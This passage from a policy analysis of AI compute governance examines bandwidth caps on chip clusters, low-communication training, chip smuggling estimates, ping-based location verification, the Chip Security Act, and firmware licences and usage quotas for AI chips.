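The estimate of 85 KB per second was scaled up from a test on only 16 chips to 128, which Scher and Thiergart name as a major source of error. Newer figures suggest that the estimate is too low. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek generates answers on groups of 144 H800 chips, with each chip producing 1,850 tokens per second on average. At 17 bits per token, such a group sends out about 570 KB per second, more than four times the proposed cap. Raising the cap to allow this rate would reduce the slowdown for the hypothetical training run from about 100-fold to about 23-fold.

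DeepSeek also reads questions on one group of chips and writes the answers on another. For each token read, the first group must send the second about 70 KB of stored results. That is roughly 33,000 times the size of the token, so under any cap of this kind both jobs would have to run on the same group. Images would also be slow to send, since a one-megabyte picture would occupy the whole connection for eight seconds. Scher and Thiergart accept that a treaty might have to confine image and video generation to specially monitored groups.

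### What DeepSeek did with slower links

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a strong model trained on chips with deliberately slowed links. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the final training run used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, and its main stage took less than two months. The model matched leading closed models of its time on many tests.

Nvidia had slowed only the H800's links between chips in the same server, and DeepSeek's engineers compensated in several ways:

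- **Extra network cards.** Each server held eight chips and eight fast network cards, so that every chip had its own 50 GB/s connection to other servers.
- **Communication during computation.** The model sends each token to a few specialised parts of itself, which sit on different chips. This took about as much time as the arithmetic. The engineers scheduled the two so that the chips exchanged data for one piece of work while they calculated another.
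- **Less traffic.** They limited each token to four servers and sent some of the data as 8-bit numbers, which halved its volume.
- **A different division of the model.** They avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, which would have needed the fastest links.

To do this, the engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processor units (about 15%) for communication, leaving fewer for computation, although a chip with full-speed links would also need some units for this. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, report a utilisation of 43.7%, which looks normal for a large run but overstates how much of the lost performance they recovered. They measured it against the chip's 16-bit speed, while most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. No one has published the same run on H100s, so the performance lost to the slow links remains unknown.

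The number of chips seems to have limited DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that halving the speed of links within servers doesn't prevent frontier training. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a strict cap on how fast a group of chips can send data to chips outside the group. The export rule didn't restrict the connections between servers, and 128 of DeepSeek's chips could together send 6.4 terabytes per second to the rest of the cluster. The cap proposed for treaties is about 50 million times lower, and better scheduling cannot make up for a difference that large.

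### Training that rarely communicates

Methods that need far less communication pose a more serious challenge. In Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each group trains alone for perhaps 100 or 500 batches and then shares only the total change in its weights. Developers can also compress what they send, such as by leaving out the smallest changes and rounding the rest.

The two savings multiply. With exchanges 100 times smaller, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example sends 1.4 GB instead of 140 GB, and only once every 100 batches. Even a 1 GB/s link, which was far too slow for ordinary training, would then delay the chips by less than two seconds every ten minutes.

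Exchanging data less often usually makes the model somewhat worse, because its copies drift apart between exchanges. Early tests used small models. Scher and Thiergart cite one in which a model with 150 million weights did about as well with 500 batches between exchanges as with normal training. In another, a model with 1.1 billion weights came out slightly worse with 125 batches between exchanges and worse still with 500.

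In 2025 a DeepMind team reported training models with billions of weights to a quality similar to that of normal training, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites this result as undermining the main premise of link limits. Google researchers also found that year that the loss in quality shrank as models grew, and that in some settings there was none.

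The public runs have grown too. Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights across three continents in late 2024. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's and about half a percent of 10^26. It scored about as well as Llama 2, a Meta model of similar size from 2023. Training data have improved since then, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the infrequent data exchanges hurt performance.

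Governments may soon rely on distributed training themselves. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), concludes that distributed training has matured rapidly since 2023 and recommends that Europe prepare its power grids and fibre networks for it. At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents, spread across clusters too small for frontier work. Distributed training could allow these clusters to be used together as one.

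This is a severe problem for rules based on the size of a site or the speed of an ordinary network. Ansari notes that the 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report a large cluster only if its network ran at 100 gigabits per second or more. The low-communication run in the table above needs about a thousandth of that speed for each group.

A cap of one megabit per second would be more effective. Sending the compressed update of the 70-billion-weight model would take about three hours for every ten minutes of computation, making training about 19 times slower. Llama 3.1 would train about 100 times slower, because the delay grows with the number of weights. Researchers would have to cut the data exchanged by another factor of 20 to 100 before the cap stopped mattering. They have already made savings of roughly that size twice, by exchanging data less often and by compressing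 it, so a treaty meant to last ten years should allow for the possibility that they will do it again. Scher and Thiergart think the gap between gradients and tokens is unlikely to close completely.

### When training consists mostly of writing text

The case for limiting how fast chips can exchange data depends on a clear distinction between training a model and using it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, blurs that distinction because the model spends much of its training generating text, as it does when people use it. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of text generation a critical bottleneck in this kind of training.

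If nine-tenths of a training run's operations go into generating attempts at problems, one group of 128 chips could do the learning while nine groups of the same size generate attempts and send it only text. Together, the ten groups would reach 10^26 FLOP in about six years, instead of the 63 years one group would need, without exchanging gradients with each other.

The writing groups still need new weights from time to time, or they will keep producing attempts from an outdated model. At one megabit per second, a full copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes 13 days to arrive. With a fast window every 48 hours, a run with 500 updates would last almost three years. If the developer could compress the updates a hundredfold, the run would take about two months. Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that the general arrangement works by training a 32-billion-weight model with attempts from computers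 around the world, though without a cap this tight.

If a finished model writes training material for a new one, the groups of chips writing it need no updates, and their traffic would look exactly like that of a busy chatbot. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits may no longer slow training much if most of its cost shifts to producing text. Developers have since moved in that direction.

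### Lower caps and smaller groups

Defenders of link limits can respond by proposing a lower cap. Scher and Thiergart expect that text could be compressed to less than one bit per token. DeepSeek's group of 144 chips would then need only about 33 KB per second, so a cap below one megabit per second could still let it serve its users. But compression that strong probably requires a language model at both ends, and a lower cap makes it even harder to deliver images and new weights. A lower cap also does nothing to restrict training text written by a finished model, which compresses as well as any other text.

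Smaller groups can each do less training on their own. With 32 chips instead of 128, the learning group in the example above would need four times as long. The size of the models that people want to use limits how small the groups can be. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 doesn't fit into the memory of a server with eight H100s, so limiting groups to eight chips would block ordinary use of such a model as well as its training. DeepSeek uses large groups for efficiency, but its model can run slowly on a single cheap server. Smaller groups would therefore make many services more expensive but not impossible.

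Either response works only if someone keeps adjusting the numbers as training methods change and can get the other parties to a treaty to agree each time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using link limits only together with mechanisms that track or limit total computation. Such mechanisms are harder to build, but a chip uses up a fixed allowance of operations at the same rate whether it is exchanging gradients, generating text or working alone.

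## Checking where a chip is

Caps on speed and on links work the same way wherever a chip is, but export rules also depend on the chip's location, which the seller often does not know. Caro (2026) notes in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that in its 2025 financial year, Nvidia earned $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, from customers billed in Singapore, while its shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. The customers handled their invoices there and had the chips sent elsewhere.

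Location verification is meant to fill this gap. The most promising method times how long a chip takes to respond to a signal, which shows the maximum distance the chip could be from the sender. Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use such a tool, and a bill before the US Congress in December 2026 would require chip tracking by law.

### How many chips smugglers divert

An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where American police can do little.

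CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two main smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies in third countries buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud companies, which can order large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and re-export some of them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also found that restricted chips reached China through university purchases.

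CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is wide because nobody can observe most of the trade. The researchers simulated both smuggling routes many times, using random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They based these values on reported cases where they could, so the result is an extrapolation from the smuggling that journalists and prosecutors happened to find. If the central figure is right, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

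Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer and higher estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents in total for 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the AI compute in China. Allegations in indictments and news investigations alone cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though many of these allegations have not been tested in court.

To estimate a total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. It used a central value of about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also made a separate estimate from the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because they share some cases and the second relies heavily on the CNAS model.

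Customs records show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain that way.

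Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that AI chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 he said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and added that one of the company's large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

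### Measuring distance with a signal

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
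4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 km:

**maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms**

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's reply 5 ms after querying it. The chip is then at most 500 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. But it could be in Kuala Lumpur or on the Indonesian island of Batam.

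This method is precise enough to catch smuggling to China. Hainan, the large Chinese island closest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, and the mainland is farther. A reply within about 19 ms rules out both Hainan and the mainland. The method is much less useful for telling Singapore from Malaysia, because only a narrow strait separates them.

The owner of a chip can easily delay a reply but can't make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't show whether it is near or far. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates two tasks. Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country takes only a single fast reply to one landmark. Finding a chip that could be anywhere takes replies to several landmarks, and the owner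 can distort the result by adding delays.

Radio links and new hollow fibres are faster than ordinary fibre, carrying signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious landmark operator would therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of delay. The chip in the example could then be up to 750 km away, which still rules out Shenzhen. IAPS also warns about "dark fibre", private lines that avoid public internet congestion. A smuggler could use one to fool a system that infers distance from typical internet speeds, but not the maximum-distance rule, which already assumes a direct line with no congestion.

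A chip also needs time to compute its signature. If signing takes 10 ms, the chip could appear up to 1,000 km farther away than it is. The operator can subtract the usual signing time, but only if the owner cannot make the chip sign faster.

Other methods are more precise but easier to fool. The ranges for the first three methods in this table come from IAPS:

| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness |
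|---|---|---|
| GPS position reported by the chip | 3–100 m | Walls block the signals, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them |
| Nearby phone masts and wifi routers | 50–500 m | Chips would need an antenna, and the public networks are insecure |
| Ping from landmarks | 10–1,000 km | Coarse, and needs secure servers in many places |
| Inspection on site | Exact | Slow and expensive, and the owner can move the chip afterwards |

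Engineers have demonstrated the ping method on Nvidia H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). According to IAPS, the method probably needs no new hardware, so manufacturers could add it to many existing chips with an update.

### Why honest chips can fail the test

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. If a cable breaks and a provider reroutes the reply from a chip in Singapore, the reply might arrive after 40 ms. The formula then allows a distance of up to 4,000 km, a range that includes much of China, although the chip has not moved. A busy network or an overloaded server can have the same effect.

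Repeating the test helps with intermittent delays. Only the fastest reply matters, because added delay can make a chip look farther away but never closer. If congestion delays nine out of ten replies at random, the chance that it delays all 50 replies in a test is about 0.5%. Repetition does not help if every reply takes the same long route.

False alarms are more common the closer a chip is to the forbidden area. A chip in Singapore has about 19 ms to answer a local landmark, which is ample for a connection within one city. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have 1.4 ms. Ordinary equipment along the way can easily add that much delay, so honest owners near the border would often fail the check unless there were a landmark very close to their chips.

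A missing reply is harder to interpret than a late one. A chip may stop answering because it is in China, or because it is broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. If regulators ignored missing replies, smugglers could avoid detection by disconnecting their chips, but treating every unresponsive chip as smuggled would lead regulators to accuse many honest owners.

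Even so, the regulator would know who had bought each chip that stopped responding, and when and where it last responded. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that once chips are overseas, the Bureau of Industry and Security has "no idea which chips they should be targeting". Pings would let the bureau set aside the chips that respond quickly and concentrate on the rest.

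### CSET's assessment

The most thorough public evaluation is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). It assessed physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several ways of locating chips remotely on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

The researchers compared pings and inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Inspections did not detect more per dollar than pings in any scenario. The ranking therefore looks robust to changes in the assumptions, but every scenario comes from the same model, so running many of them adds little if the model omits something important. The comparison also cannot show whether either method is worth its cost.

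CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. One body would keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even if it changes hands several times. An outside organisation certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security would run the landmarks, because chip companies have an interest in not finding evidence against their own customers. Companies could choose their own method at first, and the Bureau could make one compulsory after a test period.

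*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from the R Street Institute, says CSET would have the chip's firmware sign the replies, as a compromise between cheap software and secure hardware. The network would need 39 to 500 landmarks.

CSET concludes that such a system has a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS had earlier estimated that a software solution would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, but it had in mind a simple system to show that chips are outside restricted countries. CSET's plan also includes inspectors and a certified operator. Even a cost many times higher than the IAPS figure would be small compared with the value of the trade. CNAS describes one smuggled order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million.

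The researchers expect pings to produce leads and to force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but they say the amount of smuggling this would deter is unknowable. They also write that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Some controlled chips lack the secure component that would sign the replies, and chips can lose their connection. R Street points out that smugglers could also choose sites where pings from the landmarks cannot show which country a chip is in.

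### Recognising a chip by its hardware

A ping proves only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer every ping while the chip ran in China. Extracting a key takes physical access and considerable skill, but smugglers have physical access to the chips, and those with the skill could sell the service to other smugglers.

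In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its hardware. No two chips are exactly alike, and their small physical differences can serve as a fingerprint that is much harder to copy than a file. Their prototype recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy in what they call small-scale tests.

That is promising, but a small test can't rule out an error rate that would matter at scale. If a method makes no mistakes in 100 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Among 100,000 chips, that would mean about 3,000 wrong results in each round of checks. The method would also have to work as chips age and run at different temperatures.

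The check could also be fooled if taking a fingerprint is slower than answering a ping. A computer in Singapore could answer the ping, and the real chip could then supply the fingerprint from China. A secure design would have to verify that the same chip did both.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and it is mainly a maintenance service. The owner installs a small program on each server, which sends Nvidia data on power use, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are. The program only reads data and cannot change the server's settings, and Nvidia publishes its code so that customers can check this. The service estimates a chip's location from data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

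On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the tool also uses attestation. The chip signs a description of its firmware, and a server at Nvidia compares this with the expected values, either daily or on request. Attestation doesn't work on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so Nvidia has to rely on data from a program on the owner's computer, which a dishonest owner could falsify. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper chips made up most of the smuggled chips in 2024 and about half in 2025.

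Fleet Intelligence was optional until late 2026. Early in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The neoclouds' records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

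*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. That is at most about 1% of the world's AI compute, judging by Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. The new requirement will increase the number and addresses one of the two smuggling routes that CNAS describes. A smuggler who poses as a cloud company would have to keep the chips reporting from the declared site or explain why they had stopped. But the requirement does not apply to a shell company that buys a few servers from a reseller and never claims to be a cloud provider.

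Nvidia also has a commercial interest in good relations with the customers it monitors. It opposed tighter controls until recently, and it adopted this requirement three days before Huang's Senate hearing. An outside operator, which CSET recommends, would not have this interest.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks on where chips are, because a company can drop a voluntary requirement when political pressure fades. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It covers the advanced data-centre chips that already need export licences, and computers that contain them.

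Within one year of the Act becoming law, the March version would require the Commerce Department to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The rule would apply to chips already abroad only when they changed country or owner.

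The Act lets the Commerce Department decide which mechanisms to require, so pings are not mandatory. A mechanism can rely on software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads this to mean any one of about four options would be enough. The text also limits the department to techniques feasible when the Act becomes law, so the department probably could not use this provision to require a method still in development, such as fingerprinting. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

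*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of the same name by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. As quoted, the clause prevents the government from using the Act to demand either feature, but does not forbid manufacturers from adding one.

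#### The defence bill of December 2026

Supporters tried to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week, and the Senate and the president would then have to approve it. If it became law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline unchanged, the tracking requirement would apply by the end of 2027.

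The bill contains several other chip measures:

- Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said the bill contained a weaker version than the original.
- Exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China would be illegal for 18 months, according to McGuire.
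- The Commerce Department would have to require a licence for remote access to AI chips.

Blackwell chips are already too fast to qualify for case-by-case review. The ban would therefore mostly turn the existing presumption of denial into law, but it would prevent the administration from relaxing the policy during those 18 months.

The hearing at which Huang admitted the smuggling had added to the political pressure. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, presented the issue there as a rare point of agreement between the parties (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

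### Objections to tracking chips

R Street's main concern is security. The keys that would sign a chip's replies sit in a protected area meant to keep a customer's data safe even if the host computer is compromised. A new communication path to this area could give attackers a way in. They could also attack the landmarks, for example by flooding them with traffic or interfering with the delays.

Part of this risk already exists. Blackwell chips send signed statements to Nvidia's servers whenever a customer uses attestation, and a ping needs to carry only a random number and a signature. An attacker who overloads a landmark causes false alarms but doesn't gain access to anyone's data. The firmware is a more serious worry because the same new code would run on a very large number of chips, and a mistake in it could affect all of them at once. This is a reason to have outsiders test the code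 before it becomes compulsory. CSET's trial period would allow that, though a one-year deadline leaves little time.

Honest customers also bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the export rules of November 2026 have created an entirely new layer of compliance for properly vetted customers there. He would still welcome Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. IAPS similarly argues that governments have less need to restrict whole countries if buyers can show where their chips are.

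CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* discusses the concern that foreign buyers may also stop trusting American chips. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the Act reply that a ping gives only a rough location and does not expose what the chip is computing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same point. IAPS adds that the owner takes part in the check and can refuse it, although refusal would attract attention. Buyers can verify some of this if the manufacturer publishes the code, but they still have to trust that a later update won't add more functions. American law can't fully reassure them, because Congress can change it.

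Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the Act allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random. An owner who knows when inspectors will come can arrange for the right equipment to be there that day. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at short notice. The word "periodic" doesn't prevent random visits, so the Commerce Department could require them in its own rules. Pings also reduce the problem, because a landmark can send them at any hour and the reply is due within a few milliseconds, too soon for an owner to bring a cluster back from China.

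Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is not feasible on a large scale and that a chip's location reveals little about its use. CSET's assessment and the demonstration on H100s are fairly good evidence against the first claim, but the second is correct. A customer in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip would still reply to the landmark as quickly as before.

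## Chips that need permission to run

A chip that fails a location check still runs at full speed. Several proposals would change this by making the chip depend on permission that somebody has to grant. People often call all of them "kill switches", but they work differently:

| Control | What stops the chip | If nobody can reach the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | The licence expires and nobody renews it | It runs until the licence expires |
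| Usage quota | The chip has done a set amount of computation | It runs until the quota is gone |
| Remote off-switch | Someone sends a command | It keeps running |
| Geofence | The chip is outside a permitted area | It stops only if its designers treat an unknown location as forbidden |

An operating licence is separate from the export licence needed to ship the chip.

A smuggler can keep chips off the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place. An operating licence avoids this problem because the chip stops when no renewal arrives. But an honest owner's chips also stop if a renewal fails to arrive.

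*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a geofence that would switch off or slow down a chip in an unauthorised area, and concedes that such firmware features would not be perfectly secure. Errors in location checks are also more serious with a geofence than with a system that only tracks chips. If network delays make an authorised chip in Hanoi look as if it could be in China, the tracking system raises a false alarm, but the geofence switches the chip off or slows it down.

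### How an operating licence works

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware and operating licence were up to date. The manufacturer or regulator that issued the licence could refuse to renew it if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or would not take part in a required check.

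Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer might be able to add to existing chips with a firmware update:

1. **Identity.** Each chip has a permanent ID number. The owner sends it to the issuer, through a website or even by email.
2. **Request.** In one variant, the chip also generates a new random number whenever it starts, and the owner sends that too. In the main version, the issuer gives each licence a serial number instead, so the chip doesn't have to request anything.
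3. **Signature.** If the issuer approves, it writes a small file with the chip's ID, an allowance of use, and the serial or random number. It signs the file with its secret key.
4. **Check.** The chip uses the issuer's public key, which is stored in its firmware, to check the signature. It also checks that the ID is its own, that the allowance makes sense, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before (or that the random number matches).
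5. **Use.** The chip records that it has used the licence, adds the allowance to a meter and starts counting down.
6. **Expiry.** When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another stored licence. If it finds none, it stops computing and displays an error message.

A chip could also slow down when its permission expires, instead of stopping. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which chips drop to 1% of their normal performance, which would leave a cluster of 100,000 chips with the computing power of about 1,000.

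Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. His example licence is for 10^15 cycles, which would last six to seven days on an H100 running at roughly 1.8 billion cycles per second. A licence that expired on a calendar date would need a clock that keeps running when the chip has no power and that the owner can't turn back. Counting cycles avoids this, and every AI chip can do it.

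None of these steps requires a network connection, so the method is called offline licensing. The chip already holds the public key, so it can check a licence by itself. The owner can bring the licence file in on a physical drive, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for isolated data centres, and carry the chip's random number out the same way. The issuer can shut the chip down by no longer signing new licences.

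#### Where the minimal design could fail

The chip has to keep a record of which licences it has used, even after losing power, or the owner could reuse one forever. Petrie suggests storing this record in one-way fuses, which chips already use to reject outdated firmware. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last 18 days on average. In this design, a chip also loses the rest of its allowance when it is switched off, so if it restarted once a week, it would use up 100 licences in less than two years. Using random numbers instead would avoid the need for fuses, but the chip would then need a reply from the issuer every time it starts.

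Owners could also hoard licences in case the issuer stops granting them. Petrie proposes that the issuer require attestation that a chip has used its old licences before sending it new ones.

A more serious weakness is that the scheme depends on the firmware. If one signed release contains a flaw, owners who haven't installed a later one can exploit it indefinitely. An attacker with laboratory equipment might also get around the firmware. Petrie accepts this but expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Like a firmware throttle, a firmware licence is therefore better suited to owners within reach of the law.

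Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and that deployment might be possible within a year. He thought the task was probably simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter because the firmware wouldn't have to recognise any particular kind of work. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 already checks firmware signatures and blocks a return to old versions. Two years later, however, Ansari still considered it a research problem to make licences that could withstand a hostile government. The closest commercial product that O'Gara and colleagues name is Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on its chips. It is good evidence that licensing hardware features is practical, but provides little evidence about whether a licence would survive a determined attack.

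### Counting what a chip has done

Clock cycles measure a chip's running time better than the amount of computation it does. An H100 can do a limited number of operations per cycle, so 10^15 cycles allow at most about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. But cycles also pass while the chip waits for data or sits idle, which uses up the licence without computing anything. A quota meant to limit training therefore needs to count operations.

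According to Ansari, the H100's built-in counters track operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) shows that an operator can estimate the share of a chip's peak performance in use from its clock speed and just one of Nvidia's counters, which records how busy the matrix-multiplication units are. Customers don't have to change their programs. To convert this share into FLOP, the operator must also know how many bits long the numbers in the calculation are, unless the quota adjusts for bit length as TPP does.

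An operator can therefore measure fairly well how hard its chips are working, but a regulator that distrusts the operator would find this much harder. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current chips provide little data that an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful owner can modify the chips. It proposes looking for signs of activity in timing and memory behaviour, which would work even without trustworthy firmware. These signs might show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but they are statistical, so they would be a poor basis for deciding exactly when a quota has run out.

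A trustworthy count requires a meter on the chip that only goes up, keeps its value when the power is off and signs its readings. The circuit that stops the chip must read the meter often, ideally during operations that the owner cannot avoid. A second meter that measures power use can help reveal tampering. If an H100 draws nearly its maximum of about 700 watts all day while its operation counter barely moves, someone has probably tampered with the counter. Petrie argues that the chip should then cancel the rest of its allowance.

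### Why a quota for each chip is not enough

Suppose a regulator gives every H100 a quota of 10^21 FLOP. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, it lasts:

**10^21 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days**

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses 100,000 such quotas. A developer with 10,000 chips would need ten quotas per chip over 290 days, which would give the regulator nine chances to refuse a renewal. With 100,000 chips, a developer could finish the run on the first set of quotas without needing a renewal.

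Smaller quotas don't solve this. The same run, spread over 1.7 million H100s (about as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025), takes only 6 × 10^19 FLOP per chip, or less than two days' work. A quota small enough to interrupt it would also send every harmless user back to the regulator every day or two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says that a finite budget for each chip would make training above a certain scale possible only with renewed approval, but that is true only if someone adds the chips' budgets together.

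The regulator could instead give all of one owner's chips a shared quota. But a quota of 10^25 FLOP would stop a busy cluster of 100,000 H100s after about three days, even if the cluster were only running trained models. Such a cluster uses 10^26 FLOP every month. To restrict training alone, the regulator has to know how much computation went into each model.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and two others, proposes signed receipts for this purpose. A trusted processor next to the AI chip would attach a receipt to each intermediate result. If one chip put 3 × 10^20 FLOP into a set of weights and another put in 5 × 10^20, the receipt for the combined result would record 8 × 10^20. Tracing the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from gives the total for the finished model. The developer could then prove that this total is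 below a threshold without revealing anything else about the model. The processors could also block any operation that would take the total above a limit.

The receipts must not count the same work twice, and they must cover everything that enters the cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns about FLOP "laundering", in which a developer hides the results of earlier computation in data that supposedly came from outside the cluster. The log could record the size and a digital fingerprint of all outside data, which would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million sources. This would help an auditor trace a suspicious file, but a fingerprint doesn't reveal how much computation went into making the file. A developer could therefore still get around the count by training on text that another model wrote.

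Developers could close part of this gap by accounting for everything their chips did. If the receipts for training, user queries and idle time add up to the chips' full capacity, those chips could not also have been used for a secret training run. This accounting does not cover unregistered chips.

### Thousands of small locks

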